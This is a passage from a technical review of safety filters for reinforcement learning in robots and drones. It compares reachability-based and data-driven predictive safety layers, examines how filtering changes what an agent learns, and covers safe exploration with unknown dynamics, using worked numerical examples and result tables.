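Selim and colleagues tested the filter on a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.25 m/s, and on a quadrotor that accepted velocity commands of up to 5 m/s in each direction. Each robot had to reach a random goal among randomly placed, stationary obstacles. The agent was TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. The baselines included TD3 without a filter, SAILR (which blocks actions with a large cost advantage) and SECAS, the one-step safety layer of Dalal and colleagues.

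| | Selim and colleagues | TD3 alone | SAILR | SECAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtlebot: collisions | 0.0% | 17% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Turtlebot: goals reached | 55% | 38% | 50% | 53% |
| Turtlebot: mean reward | 84 | 58 | 69 | 66 |
| Turtlebot: time per decision | 80 ms | 8 ms | 30 ms | 21 ms |
| Quadrotor: collisions | 0.0% | 22% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Quadrotor: goals reached | 68% | 46% | 60% | 61% |
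| Quadrotor: mean reward | 86 | 63 | 78 | 72 |
| Quadrotor: time per decision | 81 ms | 13 ms | 42 ms | 33 ms |

The filter did not work mainly by making the robots stop, which would have increased the share of episodes that ended in neither a goal nor a collision. That share was the same with and without the filter. On the Turtlebot, TD3 alone reached the goal in 38% of episodes and crashed in 17%, and the filtered agent reached the goal in 55%, the sum of the two. On the quadrotor, TD3 alone reached the goal in 46% and crashed in 22%, and the filtered agent reached the goal in 68%.

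SECAS also had no collisions, and it needed less than half the computing time. The new filter's advantage is in performance, and on the Turtlebot the difference in goals reached is only two percentage points. The paper does not give the number of episodes behind these percentages. With 300 episodes per method, the standard error of the difference between 55% and 53% would be about four points, so the result could easily be chance. Zero collisions in 300 episodes would also be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 1%.

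Selim and colleagues describe the filter as fast enough for real-time use. On the Turtlebot, its computing time averages 80 ms, with a standard deviation of 15 ms. If the robot makes ten decisions per second, as in the group's earlier experiments, and the computing times follow a bell curve, about one calculation in ten would exceed the 100 ms available. A late calculation should make the robot brake, which would only delay it, provided that the braking itself is safe.

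The more serious problem is that the theorem does not cover the Turtlebot. A forward command moves the robot in whichever direction it faces, but in a linear model the same command always has the same effect on position. Treating this difference as noise would require a bound that allows an error of about 2.5 cm per step in each direction, at 0.25 m/s and ten steps per second. The filter would add this allowance at every step, so even a stopped robot would appear to drift towards the nearest obstacle. The paper gives no values for its noise bounds, so readers cannot check whether they cover this error.

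The quadrotor fits the theory better, because its position changes roughly in proportion to its velocity commands once it has reached the commanded speed. Selim and colleagues claim to have shown safety both mathematically and experimentally, but their proof assumes a linear system, and the Turtlebot experiment shows how the filter performs when that assumption fails.

### Black-box reachability for nonlinear robots

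A few months earlier, Selim, Alanwar and colleagues presented BRSL, a safety layer that does allow nonlinear dynamics, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022).

In BRSL, the agent proposes a whole plan instead of a single action. An ensemble of neural networks predicts what the robot will observe after each proposed action, and the agent uses that prediction to choose the next one. The ensemble learns during training and may be inaccurate. Its errors can make a plan less useful but not unsafe, because BRSL checks the plan with a separate calculation based on data recorded beforehand.

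That calculation fits a linear model with a constant term to the recorded transitions. It then widens each predicted set by three amounts: the noise bound, the range of errors that the linear model makes on the records, and an allowance for states between the records. For each state variable, the last amount is

± Lδ/2,

where L bounds how quickly the next state can change as the present one changes, and δ is the spacing of the records.

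Suppose the true dynamics are x⁺ = x², without noise, and the records start from x = 0, 0.5 and 1. The best straight line is x − 0.083, and its errors on the records range from −0.167 to +0.083. On this interval L = 2, so the allowance for gaps is 2 × 0.5/2 = 0.5. From x = 0.5, the computed set runs from −0.25 to 1.0, while the true next state is 0.25. With eleven evenly spaced records, the set shrinks to between 0.15 and 0.60. More records can never make it narrower than 0.25, because no straight line fits the curve exactly.

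BRSL repeats the fit around each planned state, but this doesn't make the model more local, because least squares with a constant term gives the same fit wherever the origin is. The error range therefore always covers the worst error anywhere in the data. For the Turtlebot, this means allowing up to about 2.5 cm per step for the unknown effect of its heading, if the data cover all headings. Over an eight-step plan, that adds up to about 20 cm. Such a slow robot can tolerate this if the gaps between obstacles are wide, but a fast vehicle that turns sharply would need far more room.

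The guarantee also depends on L, which Selim and colleagues estimate from the data. In the example, the steepest slope between neighbouring records is 1.5, although the true L is 2. Unless the engineer adds a margin, such an estimate can err only by being too low, which makes the computed sets too small. Denser records reduce the error, but the paper acknowledges that the number required grows steeply with the number of variables. The experiments used 500 recorded steps per robot, which would give fewer than five values of each variable if spread over a grid in four variables.

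To move an unsafe plan away from obstacles, BRSL measures how close each reachable set is to an obstacle. A linear program finds the smallest factor v at which the two shapes touch when both are scaled about their centres. They overlap if v is at most 1. For a one-dimensional example, suppose the robot's reachable set runs from 2.5 to 3.5 m and the obstacle from 3.75 to 4.25 m. Their centres are 1 m apart and their half-widths add up to 0.75 m, so v is about 1.33 and the sets do not overlap. BRSL calculates how v changes with each planned action and repeatedly adjusts the actions until v exceeds 1 for every reachable set.

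BRSL accepts the adjusted plan only if the plan also ends with the robot stopped. If the search runs out of time, the robot continues the previous plan. This closes the gap in the later theorem. The later filter's advantage is that it looks for the permitted first action closest to the agent's proposal, whereas BRSL stops adjusting once it finds any safe plan.

Selim and colleagues tested BRSL on the Turtlebot, a quadrotor, a point mass and a six-rotor drone in wind. In the point-mass task, the highest reward was right next to the forbidden region, so a cautious method earns less reward. The comparison also included RTS, an earlier reachability method that chooses from a small family of plans. The table shows collision rates in per cent.

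| | BRSL | RTS | SAILR | SECAS | TD3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtlebot | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 48 |
| Quadrotor | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 59 |
| Point mass | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| Six-rotor drone in wind | 0.0 | 2 | 14 | 7 | 63 |

The drone in wind was the only task in which BRSL was safer than both RTS and SECAS. BRSL also earned the highest reward in all four tasks. For the point mass, it earned 118, compared with 93 for RTS. BRSL took 30 to 72 ms per decision on average, and RTS took two to four times as long.

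The paper does not state the number of test episodes, which weakens these results as it does the later ones. On the quadrotor, TD3 alone reportedly reached the goal in 54% of episodes and collided in 59%. These add up to 113%, but an episode ends as soon as either happens, so the two percentages must come from different sets of episodes, or one of them is wrong.

Unfiltered TD3 also crashed the Turtlebot in 48% of episodes here, against 17% in the later paper, with the same speed limits and learning algorithm. The unfiltered collision rate evidently depends on details such as the placement of obstacles or the length of training. The size of the reduction is therefore weak evidence of how either filter would perform elsewhere, and the two papers do not show which method is better.

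### Filters that need only inputs and outputs

Both of these methods require measurements of the full state. Bajelani and van Heusden (2023), in *Data-Driven Safety Filter*, removed this requirement by building a predictive safety filter on DeePC's matrix of recorded windows. Each window now has three parts: T_ini past steps, N planned steps and T_ini final steps. The filter solves

minimise ‖u₀ − u_prop‖²
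subject to
- H_L(uᵈ) g = u and H_L(yᵈ) g = y,
- the past part matches the most recent measurements,
- every planned input and output stays within its limits,
- the final part lies in a terminal safe set.

The simplest terminal set is an equilibrium, which the plan must hold for T_ini steps, as in DeePC's terminal condition. Recursive feasibility then follows by the same argument as before.

For example, suppose the system is again y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + u(t), with an exact record. The output is 1 and must not exceed 1.2, and the agent proposes an input of 1. That would raise the next output to 1.5, so the filter reduces the input to 0.7, which gives 1.2. The plan can then use an input of −0.6 to bring the output to 0 and keep it there with an input of 0.

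The filter leaves no margin because the theory assumes data without noise. With the single wrong measurement from the DeePC section, a one-step version of this filter would approve the input of 1 unchanged, because the basic filter does not penalize the weights. Bajelani and van Heusden expect robust versions to tighten the constraints, which would make the filter more conservative.

They tested the filter in two simulations. The first used a linearised quadrotor that had to stay within 1 m of its starting point in each direction and tilt by no more than 0.2 radians. The filter received the positions and angles but not the six velocities. The quadrotor has four inputs and 12 state variables, so with 24-step windows, the formula from the DeePC section requires at least 179 recorded steps, or about 18 seconds of flight. The filter kept the quadrotor within its limits for 30 seconds.

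The other simulation shows an advantage of working with inputs and outputs. A car had to keep its distance from the car in front within 1 m of a set value, and its commands took effect after an unknown delay of between 0.2 and 2 seconds. A state-space model would have to include the delay explicitly, but the recorded windows already contain it, so the filter needed only enough past data, in this case 15 steps. As the delay increased, the filter kept the car further from its limits. This makes sense because with a two-second delay, a gap changing at 0.2 m/s will change by another 0.4 m before any correction begins.

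Neither test used a reinforcement learning agent; the proposed actions were random signals. Random signals are a fair test of whether the filter can keep a system within its limits, but they do not show whether an agent could learn a task with the filter in place.

Using an equilibrium as the terminal set also makes the filter extremely restrictive when the plan is short, because the set is so small. *From Raw Data to Safety* (Bajelani and van Heusden, 2024) uses a test system whose speed can change by at most 0.1 per step and whose output must stay between −1 and 1. With six-step plans and no delay, the system can return to rest at zero only from resting positions within 0.09 of zero, so the filter would confine it to roughly a tenth of the permitted range.

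They enlarge the terminal set with states from which the filter has already found a safe continuation. An online version adds each state that the real system visits. An offline version needs no further experiments. It picks a point on a planned backup trajectory, solves the filter problem from there, adds the resulting trajectory to the set and repeats until the set stops growing. Any weighted average of these states is also safe, for the same reason as in DeePRC. In the simulation, which had a one-step delay, both versions made the six-step filter much less restrictive. The proposals came from a sine wave, so this test also did not include a learning agent.

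Such a set can become hard to compute. The filter describes each state by the system's last T_ini inputs and outputs, so the cruise-control example with T_ini = 15 needs 30 numbers per state, although the car has only two state variables apart from the delay. Bajelani and van Heusden warn that overestimating the system's lag leads to extremely high-dimensional sets.

Bajelani and van Heusden (2025), in *Data-Driven Input-Output Control Barrier Functions*, do most of the computation offline by finding the largest invariant set from the data and turning it into a control barrier function. They also show that, with particular settings, the resulting filter is equivalent to a predictive safety filter. The method still assumes noise-free data, and they again tested it on a simulated system with a time delay.

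### Other ways to combine predictive control with learning

A filter keeps the agent and the predictive controller separate. In another arrangement, the predictive controller is the agent's policy. *Practical Reinforcement Learning of Stabilizing Economic MPC* (2019) describes how reinforcement learning can then adjust the weights in the controller's cost function, or the parameters of its model, instead of a neural network's weights. The controller still plans under constraints at every step.

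This arrangement protects the system only as well as the adjusted model predicts its behavior. For example, if learning adjusts the cart controller's setting for braking strength to increase reward, it may raise the setting above the true value, because braking later saves time. The controller's plans would then satisfy the constraint according to the model, but the real cart would hit the wall. A separate filter avoids this problem if the agent cannot change the filter's model.

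The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a conference paper titled *Model-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control Using Reinforcement Learning*, so researchers have considered combining reinforcement learning with data-driven controllers too.

Learning can also make DeePC faster. *From Shadow to Light* (Vahidi-Moghaddam, Haeri Boroujeni et al., 2025) reviews methods that train a neural network or a Gaussian process to reproduce the controller's decisions, so that the robot no longer has to solve an optimisation problem at each step. The network imitates a controller and does not explore, so the method is quite different from reinforcement learning. It also lacks the explicit constraint check. In the scalar example, the filter's answer of −1.06 lies exactly on the limit. A network that returned −1.04 would be off by only 2%, but the next state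 could then reach 0.516.

The safeguard can also be a controller that makes no predictions. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) describes a feedback controller that safeguards a learning component. Researchers have combined it with a data-driven predictive controller and, separately, with Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action. Both combinations outperformed the feedback controller alone but needed a shorter sampling period to guarantee the control objective. Here the feedback controller protects the data-driven predictive controller, which served as the safeguard in the filters above.

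Few papers from 2025 and 2026 seem to train a reinforcement learning agent behind a filter like the one Selim and colleagues proposed. Recent research has developed the parts separately. *Data-Driven Safety Verification using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes* (2025) uses the set of all models consistent with the data to verify that a system is safe. *Learning-based data-enabled economic predictive control with convex optimization for nonlinear systems* (2025) extends DeePC to nonlinear systems and economic objectives, and Fast-DeePC reduces DeePC's computing time.

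Most newer filters for learning agents predict danger without data-driven predictive control, using methods such as the learned quadratic program of Yin and colleagues or the filter policy of Eisele and colleagues. The simulated walking robot in the Dyna-SAuR experiments was harder to control than any system that Selim and colleagues or Bajelani and van Heusden tested.

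## How does correcting the agent's actions change what it learns?

A filter that replaces an action also changes the experience the agent learns from. Suppose the agent chooses to let the cart coast, but the filter makes it brake. The reward and the next state then result from braking, and the learning algorithm has to link them to either the action the agent chose or the one the filter applied.

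### Which action to store

Reinforcement learning algorithms learn from records of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, explain that *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's own choices, have to store the proposed action. The filter then counts as part of the system, so the cart's agent learns that proposing to coast at this distance makes the cart slow down. *Off-policy* algorithms can also learn from actions that something else chose, so they can store either the proposed action or the executed one. Those that store the executed action treat the filter as an expert to learn from.

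### Many proposals, one result

Suppose an action is a single number u with reward 1 − u², and the filter lowers every proposal above 0.5 to 0.5. The last column of the table subtracts a penalty equal to the square of the correction.

| Proposed action | Executed action | Reward | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
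| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −1.50 |

Without the penalty, proposals of 0.6, 1 and 2 all earn 0.75. An agent that currently proposes 1 gets the same reward if it proposes slightly more or slightly less, so the reward does not steer it towards the best action, 0.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect *action aliasing*. Many algorithms train a *critic*, a network that estimates the long-run reward of each action, and adjust the policy in the direction that raises this estimate. If the critic learns from proposed actions, its estimates stop varying in the direction that crosses the safety limit. In the paper's example, a simulated quadrotor in one fixed state, the policy still proposed unsafe actions after 50 updates, and the corrected action was not the best safe one.

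Random exploration restores part of the signal. If the proposals follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, about 16% fall below 0.5, where the reward varies with the proposal. The average reward then changes by −0.075 per unit of the mean, compared with −2 without a filter. The agent moves in the right direction, but the signal is less than a twentieth as strong.

### Gradients through the filter

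A designer can instead treat the filter as the last layer of the policy and train the critic on executed actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows how this changes the learning rules.

They first showed that moving the best action to the nearest safe one does not generally give the best safe action. For example, let u₁ and u₂ be the speeds of a robot's left and right wheels, with the learned value

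−(u₁ − 2)² − 4(u₂ − u₁)².

The best action is (2, 2), which drives the robot straight ahead. If the left wheel may not exceed 1, the nearest safe action is (1, 2), which makes the robot swerve and has a value of −5, but the best safe action is (1, 1), with a value of −1. For Q-learning, Gros and colleagues therefore recommend searching the safe actions directly for the one with the highest value.

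Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters θ instead. For a policy π that always chooses the same action in a given state, the corrected gradient is

∇J = E[ ∇_θ π(x) · M(x) · ∇_u A(x, u) ],

where A is the advantage and u is the executed action. The matrix M describes how the executed action responds to small changes in the proposal. It is the identity when the filter does not intervene. When the proposal crosses a flat limit, M removes the part of the slope that points across the limit and keeps the part that runs along it.

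In the wheel example, the slope of the value at (1, 2) is (10, −8). M removes the 10 and keeps the −8, so the agent learns to propose a lower speed for the right wheel until the robot drives straight. Without M, the update would also raise the proposed speed of the left wheel. The filter would cancel that change in this state, but the same network parameters also affect the robot's actions in other states.

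With only one action variable, M is zero whenever the filter intervenes. The corrected gradient is then accurate but gives the agent no direction to follow, so this design does not solve the aliasing problem.

For policies that draw random actions, the rule of Gros and colleagues uses the advantage of the executed action to adjust the probability of the proposed one. Suppose the earlier policy, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, proposes 1.5 and the filter lowers it to 0.5. The reward of 0.75 is slightly below the policy's average of 0.77, so the correct update makes 1.5 less likely and lowers the mean. If the algorithm adjusted the probability of 0.5 instead, it would raise the mean, away from the best action. Averaged over all proposals, this mistake would shrink the slope from −0.075 to about −0.026.

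Markgraf and colleagues proved that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable countermeasures that design could match or outperform the other.

### Penalising corrections

The usual countermeasure is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes, most often

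α ‖u_prop − u_safe‖²,

where α sets the strength. The last column of the earlier table uses α = 1. Proposals of 0.6, 1 and 2 now have different scores, and the slope at 1 is −1 instead of 0. It leads the agent back to 0.5, from where the ordinary reward leads it on to 0. A constant penalty for every correction would leave the scores of these three proposals equal. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which penalties proportional to the correction often did better than constant ones.

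Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that a correction identifies an unsafe proposed action before any violation happens, and that the size of the correction shows how unsafe the action was.

The penalty can also make the agent too cautious. If the best action is exactly at the limit, a policy that explores at random will aim below it so that fewer of its proposals are penalized.

If the filter is part of the policy, adding a penalty to the reward does not restore the missing direction, because M still removes it. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second critic that predicts the penalty for each *proposed* action. The policy can follow this critic's slope without going through the filter.

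### A drone that trained with its filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested three changes to training: filtering the actions, penalising corrections, and starting episodes only from states where the filter can find a safe plan. The last change rules out starting with the cart at 4 m and moving at 3 m/s, for example, because it could not stop in time.

The task was to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, along a figure of eight in five seconds. The position limits were 5% smaller than the path, so the drone could not follow it exactly without violating them. The agent used PPO, a standard on-policy algorithm. The predictive safety filter used the quadrotor's equations of motion and a measured bound on their error, so the dynamics were largely known. The researchers trained each version five times and tested it from 100 safe starting points. The highest possible return was 250.

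The first two versions in the table trained without a filter, and one of them received a penalty of 0.1 for each violation. The other three used all three changes.

| | No filter, no penalty | No filter, violation penalty | Filter, α = 1 | Filter, α = 10 | Filter, α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps with a violation | 82.8% | 67.0% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| Return, tested with the filter | 200.2 | 210.3 | 214.1 | 210.7 | 202.4 |
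| Return, tested without the filter | 222.1 | 222.2 | 31.2 | 210.7 | 202.3 |
| Time per training step (ms) | 2.3 | 2.8 | 11.6 | 13.5 | 12.6 |

Using the filter during training eliminated almost all violations. The remaining 0.22% occurred because the researchers had softened the filter's limits so that it would always find a solution. No version violated the limits when tested with the filter.

The gain in final return was small. At α = 1, the agent's return was 7% higher than the return of the agent trained without a filter or penalty, but only 2% higher than the best unfiltered agent's. The standard deviation of each figure was about 14 or more, so the 2% difference could be due to chance.

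The agents trained with action filtering and safe starts needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200 than the agent trained without a filter or penalty. But each step took about five times as long to compute, so reaching that return on this simulator would take about twice as long. The smaller number of steps would matter more on a real robot, where each step takes a fixed amount of time.

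An agent can come to depend on the filter. At α = 1, removing the filter reduced the return from 214.1 to 31.2, because the agent had learned to fly with the filter correcting its unsafe commands. The stronger penalty at α = 10 slightly lowered the return with the filter on, but removing the filter no longer reduced it. The agent still needed the filter to stay within the limits.

Adding a filter only after training can also make an agent perform badly. The unpenalised agent's return fell from 222.1 to 200.2. One cause is *chattering*, where the commands oscillate because the agent keeps proposing an unsafe action and the filter keeps stopping it. At α = 1, the filtered agent's commands changed less than half as fast.

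The researchers also trained agents in a more detailed simulator and flew each one five times on a real Crazyflie. With the filter on, the agent trained with α = 1 had a return of 316.1, compared with 263.5 for the unpenalised agent and 311.7 for one trained with a violation penalty of 1. During training, the α = 1 agent violated a limit in 6.3% of steps, compared with 47.7% for the unpenalised agent and 14.3% for the one with the violation penalty. The researchers excluded outliers when they set the filter's error bound at 0.0515. The largest error they measured was 0.1267, so the filter's guarantee did not cover every error they had seen.

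### Does filtering limit the best possible performance?

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, an agent can train behind a filter without giving up any return that a safe policy could earn. Their result concerns the largest invariant set within the safety limits. A *perfect* filter satisfies two conditions in every state of this set:

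1. Whatever the agent proposes, the executed action keeps the system in the set.
2. If the proposed action would keep the system in the set, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The theorem also requires that every episode start in the set, that rewards be bounded, and that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter stay the same over time.

A perfect filter never changes the actions of a safe policy, so that policy earns the same return with the filter as without it. The best return with the filter is therefore at least as high as that of the best safe policy. It cannot be higher, because every policy executes only safe actions when the filter is on. So an agent that comes within ε of the best return with the filter also comes within ε of the best safe policy's return, provided that the filter stays on.

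The flat signal can still be a problem despite this result. In the one-number example, the best proposal, 0, still earns a reward of 1 with the filter, but an agent stuck proposing 1 may never find it. Oh and colleagues prove that an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges when the filter is added, but deep reinforcement learning algorithms rarely have a convergence guarantee even without a filter. The theorem also compares the agent only with safe policies. The drone earned more by violating its limits, and no filter can preserve that return.

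Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car. One task was to reach a goal among pillars, and the other was to drive fast around a circle inside walls. Both filters used a fallback policy and a safety score learned beforehand in simulation. The value-based filter relied on the score alone. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and accepted the action if the car stopped safely.

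In five training runs per task, the agent with the rollout-based filter never violated a constraint. The agent with the value-based filter did, but less often than CPO or an unfiltered agent whose episodes ended at each violation. Both filtered agents earned returns at least as high as the unfiltered agent's. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter also learned faster and earned more than all the others, probably because driving fast near the walls otherwise caused many crashes.

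These results are consistent with the theorem, but neither filter was known to be perfect. Matching an unfiltered agent also does not prove that a policy is the best safe one. The rollout-based filter also needs an accurate simulator.

### Filters built from data

A filter built from limited data will usually reject some safe actions, which violates the second condition. Suppose the reward is u and the true safe limit on u is 0.5, but uncertainty about the model makes the filter cap u at 0.3. The agent can then never earn more than 0.3, however long it trains. Filtering would still preserve the best policy among those the filter allows, by Oh and colleagues' argument, but that policy earns 40% less than the best safe one.

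A filter that accepts some unsafe actions breaks the first condition, and learning can make violations more frequent. Suppose the filter correctly lowers most proposals above 0.5 but wrongly accepts those between 0.8 and 0.9. Random proposals would rarely fall in this range, but an agent that found it by chance would earn more reward there and could learn to propose 0.9 every time. The violation rate measured with random proposals can therefore be far below the trained agent's rate.

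Filters that improve as data arrive also violate the requirement that the filter stay the same. Suppose the filter's limit rises from 0.3 to 0.5 during training. Before the change, a proposal of 0.5 earned a reward of 0.3, but the same proposal now earns 0.5. An off-policy algorithm that reuses the old record would learn from an outdated reward. If it had stored the executed action instead, the record would still be correct, because an action of 0.3 still earns 0.3.

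Some predictive filters, such as BRSL, keep following their previous plan when they cannot find a new one in time. The same proposal in the same state can then lead to different actions, depending on a plan that the agent does not observe. Such a filter does not fit the theorem's definition, even if it never allows a constraint violation.

### A comparison with a known model

If an accurate model is available, engineers can avoid the changing filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model and MPC to compute the safe combinations of state and action before training. Their filter moves each unsafe proposal into this set during and after training.

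They tested the method on a nonlinear laboratory machine with one degree of freedom and report successful exploration and stable convergence on the hardware. Computing the set beforehand avoids solving a predictive control problem at every step, which is often too slow for machines that need many decisions per second. It also keeps the filter the same throughout training, as the theorem of Oh and colleagues requires.

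With unknown dynamics, the set would have to be safe for every model consistent with the data, and engineers would have to recompute it to benefit from new records. The computation can also become very large. A table with 100 values for each variable would need a million entries for a single joint with a position, a speed and a motor command, and 10³² entries for a quadrotor with 12 state variables and four inputs.

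## What data must exist before learning starts, and what if the system is nonlinear or changes?

A filter built from data needs informative records before it can protect anything, but collecting informative records can itself be dangerous. Suppose a state x must stay between −1 and 1 and follows

x⁺ = x + bu + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1,

and the engineer knows only that b lies between 0.5 and 2. From x = 0, the largest input that is certain to be safe is 0.45, because 2 × 0.45 + 0.1 = 1. If this input moves the state to 0.45, b must lie between 0.78 and 1.22. The largest safe input from x = 0 is now about 0.74, and a test with that input would determine b to within ±0.14. Each safe test allows a bolder one, but the first requires a known upper bound on b, just as the cart needed a bound on its braking strength.

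### Where the first data can come from

Many machines already have a controller that keeps them within their limits, such as a human operator or a cautious feedback rule. Records from this controller are safe to collect but may contain little information. In an earlier example, records made under the rule u = −0.5x fitted both a = 1, b = 1 and a = 1.5, b = 2. The engineer can add a small probing signal p to the input, which makes the next state 0.5x + p under the first model and 0.5x + 2p under the second. If noise of up to 0.1 affects each step, a single probe is certain to distinguish the models only if p exceeds 0.2. The limits must leave room for the 0.4 or more that the probe could add to the state. As Schoellig and colleagues point out, safety constraints can prevent engineers from exciting a system freely. This approach also relies on the existing controller being safe, which people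 often know from experience rather than from a proof.

If the system is unstable, collecting several short runs is safer than collecting one long one. Suppose the system follows x⁺ = 1.2x + u, and each run starts at 0 with random inputs of up to 0.1. After six steps the state is still within ±1, but after 20 it could reach 18.7. Six of these six-step runs can supply enough data for DeePC with one past step and four planned steps. The engineer has to know how fast the system can diverge, and something has to return it to its starting state after each run.

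Constraint violations are harmless in a simulator, but a simulator requires equations for the system. Schoellig and colleagues describe training in simulation as common in robotics, often with *domain randomisation*, which varies properties such as mass and friction during training. The engineer chooses the ranges, and the real machine may lie outside them. DeePC cannot simply pool records from these different simulated systems. If one system follows x⁺ = 0.5x and another follows x⁺ = 0.6x, a state of 1 moves to 0.5 in the first and 0.6 in the second. Subtracting the first record from the second gives a state that moves from 0 to 0.1 without any input, which neither system can do.

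### Exploring outwards from a small safe region

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, extend the idea of increasingly bold tests to nonlinear systems. They assume that:

- The engineer knows the constraints and a bound on the noise, and the sensors measure the full state.
- The system starts in a safe set that a known controller makes invariant under every model still considered possible.
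- Within that set, the agent can steer from any state to any other in a limited number of steps.
- The engineer knows a bound B on how irregular the dynamics are, measured by a norm that depends on the chosen Gaussian process kernel.

The last assumption determines the width of the confidence band μ ± √β σ around the model's predictions:

√β = B + √( ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(n/δ) ).

K is the kernel matrix of the records, s the noise level, n the number of state variables and δ the permitted probability of failure. For a kernel with a prior variance of 1, B = 1, n = 4, δ = 0.05 and a single record with s = 0.1, the band extends 4.7 standard deviations to each side, compared with only two in the terrain example. If B is too small, the band may exclude the true dynamics. Data cannot rule this out, because a function can always be more irregular between the recorded points.

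Each exploratory plan must stay within the limits and end in the safe set under every model in the band. At least one of those models must also predict that the plan will pass through a state and action where the band is still wide. The real system may follow a different model and never reach that point, but its path then differs from the prediction, and the difference also provides information about the dynamics.

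To make this precise, suppose the model is accurate to within ε_c all along the real path. After h steps, the real and predicted states can differ by at most

(ε_c + w̄)(1 + L + … + Lʰ⁻¹),

where w̄ bounds the noise and L limits how strongly one step magnifies a difference between two states. The agent therefore aims for points where the uncertainty is at least

ε_d = ε_c + L_w (ε_c + w̄)(1 + L + … + Lᴴ⁻¹),

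where H is the length of the plan and L_w limits how quickly the uncertainty changes from one state to the next. Such a plan is certain to produce at least one measurement where the uncertainty was ε_c or more. With ε_c = 0.01, L = 1.1, L_w = 1 and no noise, ε_d is 0.17 for ten-step plans and 0.58 for 20-step plans. Longer plans therefore guarantee less precise knowledge for the same ε_c. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds grow exponentially with the length of the plan when L exceeds 1.

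Every plan ends in the safe set, so exploration can continue without anyone resetting the system. The practical version, SageDynX, plans again as soon as it has an informative measurement. It doesn't return to the safe set first, but only makes sure that a safe way back exists. To limit exploration to what the task requires, it compares the highest reward possible under any model in the band with the reward it can already guarantee at each update, and stops exploring when the two are close.

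The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never violates a constraint, stops exploring after a bounded number of updates and finds a nearly optimal policy. The regions that UPSi and Dyna-SAuR treat as certain also grow with data, but neither method has a proof that the agent will explore far enough. The optimality claim covers only rewards over a fixed number of steps, and only policies that the agent can reach from its initial ones through a continuous series of safe policies. For example, if a car can stop before a ditch or clear it at full speed, but falls in at every speed between, safe exploration will never discover the jump. The claim also requires the agent to know the dynamics inside the initial safe set to within ε_c, so someone has to collect data there first.

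Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated drone following a heart-shaped path and a simulated car following a path around a track. They compared it with one baseline that never learned and another that explored for 500 or 1,000 steps before attempting the task. Over ten runs, SageDynX's total deviation from the path of a controller that knew the true dynamics was about a tenth of the baselines'. Computing a sequence of actions for the car took 32 milliseconds on average. To keep the computation manageable, the software checks a limited family of policies against a finite sample of models. Prajapat and colleagues say this can preserve the safety guarantee. The main comparison measures tracking, not constraint violations, so the case for safety rests largely on the theorem and its assumptions.

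### When the dynamics are nonlinear

According to *An overview of systems-theoretic guarantees in data-driven model predictive control* (2024), data-driven predictive control can guarantee that a linear system with bounded noise stays within its output limits by tightening those limits by a bound on the prediction error. That bound depends on Willems' lemma, which does not hold for nonlinear systems in general. In Schoellig and colleagues' car simulation, the dynamics are linear on flat ground, and DeePC matched MPC with an exact model once it had the required 51 recorded steps. On bumpy ground with noisy measurements, DeePC needed more data and still left an error at the target. With suitable tuning, it approached the performance of MPC with a model that ignored the bumps.

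If the engineer knows which nonlinear functions occur in the dynamics, the data are only needed to determine their coefficients. For x⁺ = x², one noise-free record from a nonzero state is enough. Schoellig and colleagues list robust constraint satisfaction among the guarantees available for models of this type. This guarantee requires a complete list of functions, because a missing function causes errors that the noise bound may not cover. Planning with DeePC also becomes harder because the average of two records is no longer a possible record. For example, averaging the records that start at x = 0 and x = 1 gives a transition from 0.5 to 0.5, but the system actually moves from 0.5 to 0.25.

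*Koopman methods* look for functions of the state that evolve linearly together. For example, the system x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁, x₂⁺ = 0.8x₂ + x₁² becomes linear when z = x₁² is added as a third variable, because z⁺ = 0.25z. For x⁺ = x², however, a linear description would need x², x⁴, x⁸ and so on. Even the first example stops being linear if x₁ has an input u, because the square of 0.5x₁ + u contains the product x₁u. A finite list of functions usually leaves an error. Berberich, Köhler and colleagues (2021), in *Linear tracking MPC for nonlinear systems Part II*, noted that Koopman methods typically offered no guarantees for the controlled system.

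Their own method uses only the most recent measurements as its record. Near any operating point, a smooth system is nearly *affine* (linear plus a constant), and the record follows the system from one operating point to the next. Because of the constant, Willems' lemma must also require the weights to add up to 1. Suppose x⁺ = 0.5x + 1, and the recorded transitions are 0 → 1 and 2 → 2. To predict what follows x = 4, the weights (−1, 2) correctly give 3. The weights (0, 2) also reproduce x = 4, but they predict 4 because they count the constant twice.

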